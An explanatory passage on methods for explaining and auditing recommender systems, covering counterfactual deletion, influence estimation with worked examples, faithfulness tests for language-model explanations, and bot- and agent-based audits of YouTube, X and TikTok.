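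The guarantee does not extend to a transformer, because deleting one video changes the attention weights of all the others. Engineers can still delete videos from the history and rerun the trained model. For a history of 50 videos, this takes 50 runs to test every single video, 1,225 for every pair and 19,600 for every group of three. If deleting a group changes the recommendation, that result holds for that copy of the model, but engineers cannot be sure that the group is the smallest that does so unless they test every smaller one. The shortened histories may also be unlike any in the training data.

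Deleting only one watched video at a time can miss the cause of a recommendation. Suppose a newcomer to the six-viewer platform has watched A and B, and the model recommends E, another repair video, with a score of 1.00. Deleting the watch of A lowers E's score to 0.44, and deleting the watch of B lowers it to 0.56. In both cases, E stays well ahead of the dance videos, which score 0. E loses its lead only when we delete both watches.

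### Influence estimation

A counterfactual explanation of this kind changes one viewer's history and leaves the trained model alone. Influence estimation asks how the output would change if a record had been missing from the training data, including a record of somebody else's behaviour. The direct way to find out is to delete the record and train again. Influence functions, a standard technique from statistics, estimate the answer without retraining:

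change in score ≈ g · H⁻¹ · r

In this formula, r describes how the deleted record pushes on each of the model's parameters. H, a table of second derivatives, describes how strongly all the records together keep the parameters at their current values. g describes how much the score in question changes with each parameter.

When there is only one parameter, we can check the estimate by hand. Suppose the six-viewer platform shows video E to viewers 1, 2 and 3, and only viewer 3 ignores it. E's repair value is then 0.615. Viewer 3's record pushes this value down with a strength of r = 2 × 0.788 × 0.485 = 0.764. H is twice the sum of the squares of the three viewers' repair numbers, or about 9.1. Removing viewer 3's record should therefore raise E's value by about 0.764 ÷ 9.1 = 0.084, to 0.699.

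Refitting the model without that record gives 0.712, so the estimate captures about 86 per cent of the true change. For another viewer with a repair number of 0.788, g is also 0.788, and the estimated score for E is 0.55, while the true score is 0.56. The estimate falls short because H still includes the deleted record. This error is smaller when there are millions of records, because each one matters less.

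Large networks bring other difficulties, starting with the size of H. It has a row and a column for every parameter, so a model with a million parameters needs a table of a trillion numbers. For Meta's recommender with 1.5 trillion parameters, the table would have more than 2 × 10²⁴. Engineers can avoid writing out the full table by approximating the product of H⁻¹ and r, or by considering only the network's last layer. Another shortcut needs less computation because it ignores H and measures whether the record and the recommendation pushed the parameters in similar directions at several points during training. Each shortcut makes the estimate less exact.

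Even perfect estimates of each record's effect cannot simply be added to find the effect of several records together. In the six-viewer model, deleting viewers 1 and 2 together lowered viewer 3's score for B by far more than the sum of their separate effects.

The estimates are also hard to check, because retraining changes a network's predictions even when the data stay the same. Suppose copies of a model typically differ by 0.8 seconds in the viewing time they predict for a video, and the estimated influence of one record is 0.01 seconds. To measure that effect with a standard error of half its size, engineers would have to train about 51,000 copies with the record and 51,000 without it. Groups of records are much easier to test. If 40 friends of an uploader clicked on a video, for example, engineers can delete those records, retrain a few copies and see whether the video still ranks highly.

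Researchers can use an influence estimate to choose which records to examine, then rerun or retrain the model without them to check whether the recommendation changes.

### Explanations written by language models

A language model can turn the results of such tests into readable sentences. It can also write a reason without any test, using only the titles of the recommended video and the videos someone has watched.

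Suppose the tennis fan who is shown jazz because other tennis viewers watch it also once watched a short piano clip. A language model that is given only the video titles will probably write that the viewer enjoys piano music. This guess is sensible but may be wrong, because the language model has no access to other people's viewing records or to the recommender's parameters. Ghazimatin and colleagues argue that only the company running a recommender can produce true explanations of it, while outsiders can produce only justifications that look convincing.

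Engineers can test an explanation's faithfulness by deleting the video it names from the viewer's history and running the recommender again. They should compare the result with deleting a random video from the same history. Suppose they test 100 recommendations. If the recommended video leaves the top ten in 30 cases after they delete the named video, and in 28 after they delete a random one, the explanations are hardly better than chance. If the figures are 70 and 28, the explanations usually name a video that mattered. Engineers should also delete groups of similar videos, because any one of them may be enough to sustain the recommendation. For the newcomer who watched A and B, either video alone was enough to keep E in first place.

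Engineers can also test the language model by telling it that a video the recommender ranked near the bottom came first, and asking it to explain why. If this explanation is as fluent and confident as the others, fluency and confidence are not evidence that an explanation is correct.

Asking people whether an explanation seems useful does not test whether it is faithful. Ghazimatin and colleagues asked paid workers to imagine being the customer and rate explanations from 1 to 3. PRINCE's explanations averaged 1.91. Explanations that traced a path through other customers averaged 1.78, although the researchers had not selected those paths by checking whether they changed the recommendation. One path linked the customer to a stroller through a stranger who had liked both the stroller and a hair paste the customer also liked. The researchers also planted an irrelevant explanation in each batch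 and discarded the answers of workers who rated it "completely useful", which removed about a quarter of all ratings. None of these explanations came from a language model, but smoother prose would probably make unfaithful explanations seem more useful.

A safer arrangement is to find the decisive records first and use the language model only to put them into words. Engineers would still have to check that the model has not added other reasons. Explanations also need checking when the recommender is itself a language model, as with YouTube's PLUM. The code identifying the recommended video and a paragraph about why it was chosen are separate outputs, and the paragraph may not describe the calculation that produced the code.

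### Test accounts on YouTube

Outside researchers can control what an account does, though they cannot delete records from a platform's training data. Many audits use automated accounts to follow the platform's recommendations and record which videos they lead to. These audits alone do not show that the recommender made anyone's viewing more extreme, because a real viewer might have chosen equally extreme videos without it.

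Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, dealt with this by starting from real people's viewing. Their data came from a panel of 87,988 Americans whose desktop browsing was on record. From these they chose 125 histories of 120 videos each, most of them with heavy far-right viewing. For each history, four accounts watched the same first 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about all of them. One account then watched the person's next 60 videos. The other three followed a rule:

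- always play the first video in the sidebar
- play a random one of the top 30 in the sidebar
- play a random one of the top 15 on the homepage

The researchers gave each video a score for how partisan its channel was, then calculated

preference = score of the person's videos − score of the rule-following account's videos

If the person's next 60 videos average 0.15 and the sidebar account's videos average 0.09, the preference is 0.06. A positive number means the person chose more partisan videos than YouTube's recommendations would have supplied.

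The difference was small for people who watched mostly centrist channels and grew with the amount of far-right viewing. The recommender's suggestions were more moderate than what the heaviest far-right viewers went on to watch, and the homepage was more moderate than the sidebar. A separate run with far-left histories gave similar results.

In a second experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to a moderate person's videos. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar after about 30 moderate videos, whether the account had watched 30 far-right videos or 120. The homepage changed more slowly, particularly for accounts with the longer history, and a few far-right videos remained there after 90 moderate ones.

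Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that people's own preferences mostly determine what they watch on YouTube. Their experiment more firmly supports the narrower claim that viewers who stopped choosing and let YouTube choose would have seen less partisan videos. It cannot show what they would have watched if YouTube had never recommended anything, because earlier recommendations may have helped form the habits in their viewing histories.

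The study also has practical limits. It left out phones, and its accounts did months' worth of viewing in two or three days. About a fifth of the videos had no partisan score. YouTube had changed how it treated borderline videos in 2019, so the results cannot show whether earlier complaints about radicalisation were justified.

### AI agents as test viewers on X

Accounts that follow a simple rule don't behave like people, and replaying real histories limits researchers to the people in their data. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) instead had a language model, GPT-4o, decide whether each account would like a post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. They wrote 14 personas, each with an age, gender, location, education and political outlook drawn from US survey data, and ran 80 accounts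 for each persona.

The 1,120 accounts used X from 5 to 28 November 2024, just after the US presidential election. Each was scheduled for four sessions a day in the algorithmic For You feed and four in the chronological Following feed. Together they were shown posts more than 200,000 times. The table gives the average share of each kind of post in the two feeds. The For You figures are calculated from the published changes.

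| Kind of post | Following | For You | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | 43.4% | +14.2% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | 18.4% | +23.3% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | 6.1% | −6.1% (not significant) |
| Polarising | 14.0% | 18.5% | +32.3% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | 5.4% | +39.2% |

The averages do not show the large differences between personas. The For You feed raised the share of toxic posts by 80.3 per cent for left-leaning accounts and had no clear effect on it for right-leaning ones. It showed both groups more right-leaning posts, and showed right-leaning accounts 17 per cent fewer left-leaning posts.

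The researchers also tested whether a person's apparent age, gender or location affects their feed on X. For each persona, they left 20 accounts with the original profile and changed one of these traits in each of three other groups of 20. They signalled age with a birth date, gender with a display name and location with an internet address. The instructions to GPT-4o stayed the same, so any consistent difference in the feeds should come from the profile.

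Averaged over all personas, these changes had no effect that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. But the same change seemed to shift the feed in different directions for different personas. Of 252 estimates, 26 were statistically significant, compared with about 13 expected by chance. Joint tests also detected effects for all six measured outcomes. Because each group had only 20 accounts, Morosini and colleagues treat the individual estimates as exploratory.

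These accounts were new and had instructions to react to at least one post in five. Their viewing time on each post depended on how long GPT-4o took to respond, and viewing time can affect ranking. X has since replaced the system tested, so the percentages describe its feed in late 2024.

### Behaviour and causes

Both experiments can identify causes of a limited kind. If researchers change only an account's birth date and its feed changes consistently, they know that the birth date caused the difference, but not how. The ranking model might use age as an input, retrieval might find different candidates, or a filter might apply only to some ages. Bekavac and Mayer say the same of all audits that rely on outputs, which can show how a system behaves but not why. They cite a review of 176 audit studies in which only one examined source code, and that one did not concern a recommender.

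The comparison of X's two feeds leaves even more possible explanations. For You includes posts from accounts the viewer does not follow, so the extra toxic posts could come from the wider choice of posts, the ranking model or the weights. Angry replies are a less likely explanation. People who reply angrily to posts they dislike may cause X to show them more, but the accounts in this comparison could not reply, so any angry replies responsible must have come from other people.

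*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier studies that used test accounts to examine the recommender's behaviour, and found that their results were hard to reproduce and often held only for a short time. *Algorithmic Audits on TikTok*, a summary from KInIT, the Slovak research institute involved, recommends continuous audits, the same tests on several platforms and more realistic accounts.

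More recent audits of TikTok have tried to be more realistic. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) used a language model to identify each video's topic and stance from its description, transcript and on-screen text, so that a test account could react accordingly. *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (2026) gave accounts different ages in several countries and collected 36,971 videos. The accounts still had no friends and used only one device. A language model also classified which videos were harmful, and the researchers had compared its classifications with a reference set of only 300 videos.

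Two audits of the same feed may therefore disagree without either being wrong. *ClipMind* (Gong, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) found no evidence that TikTok led accounts interested in war or mental health into rabbit holes of extreme content. The Commission's preliminary finding of November 2026 went against TikTok on mental health, but it concerned repeated exposure to videos about subjects such as sadness, which need not be extreme individually, and whether TikTok had done enough about the risk.

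Under the Digital Services Act, regulators can require the largest platforms to explain the design and logic of their recommenders, and approved researchers can request data, which may include code. With that access, regulators and researchers could use some of the methods that only engineers can use now.

| Question | Method that can answer it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| What kinds of data does the platform use? | Its list of main parameters | Why one viewer got one video |
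| Which of a viewer's own actions were decisive? | Counterfactual explanation | Other people's part in training the model |
| Which other people's records mattered? | Influence estimation, checked by retraining | Effects smaller than the differences between copies |
| Is a written reason faithful? | Deleting what it names and rerunning the model | Causes that the reason leaves out |
| What does a learned feature represent? | Sparse autoencoder, then changing the feature | Whether another set of features fits as well |
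| Which rules and weights applied? | Code audit with the live settings | Why the model made its predictions |
| Does the feed respond to age or gender? | Matched test accounts | Which part of the system responds |
| Are recommendations more extreme than viewers' own choices? | Counterfactual bots | How past recommendations shaped those choices |
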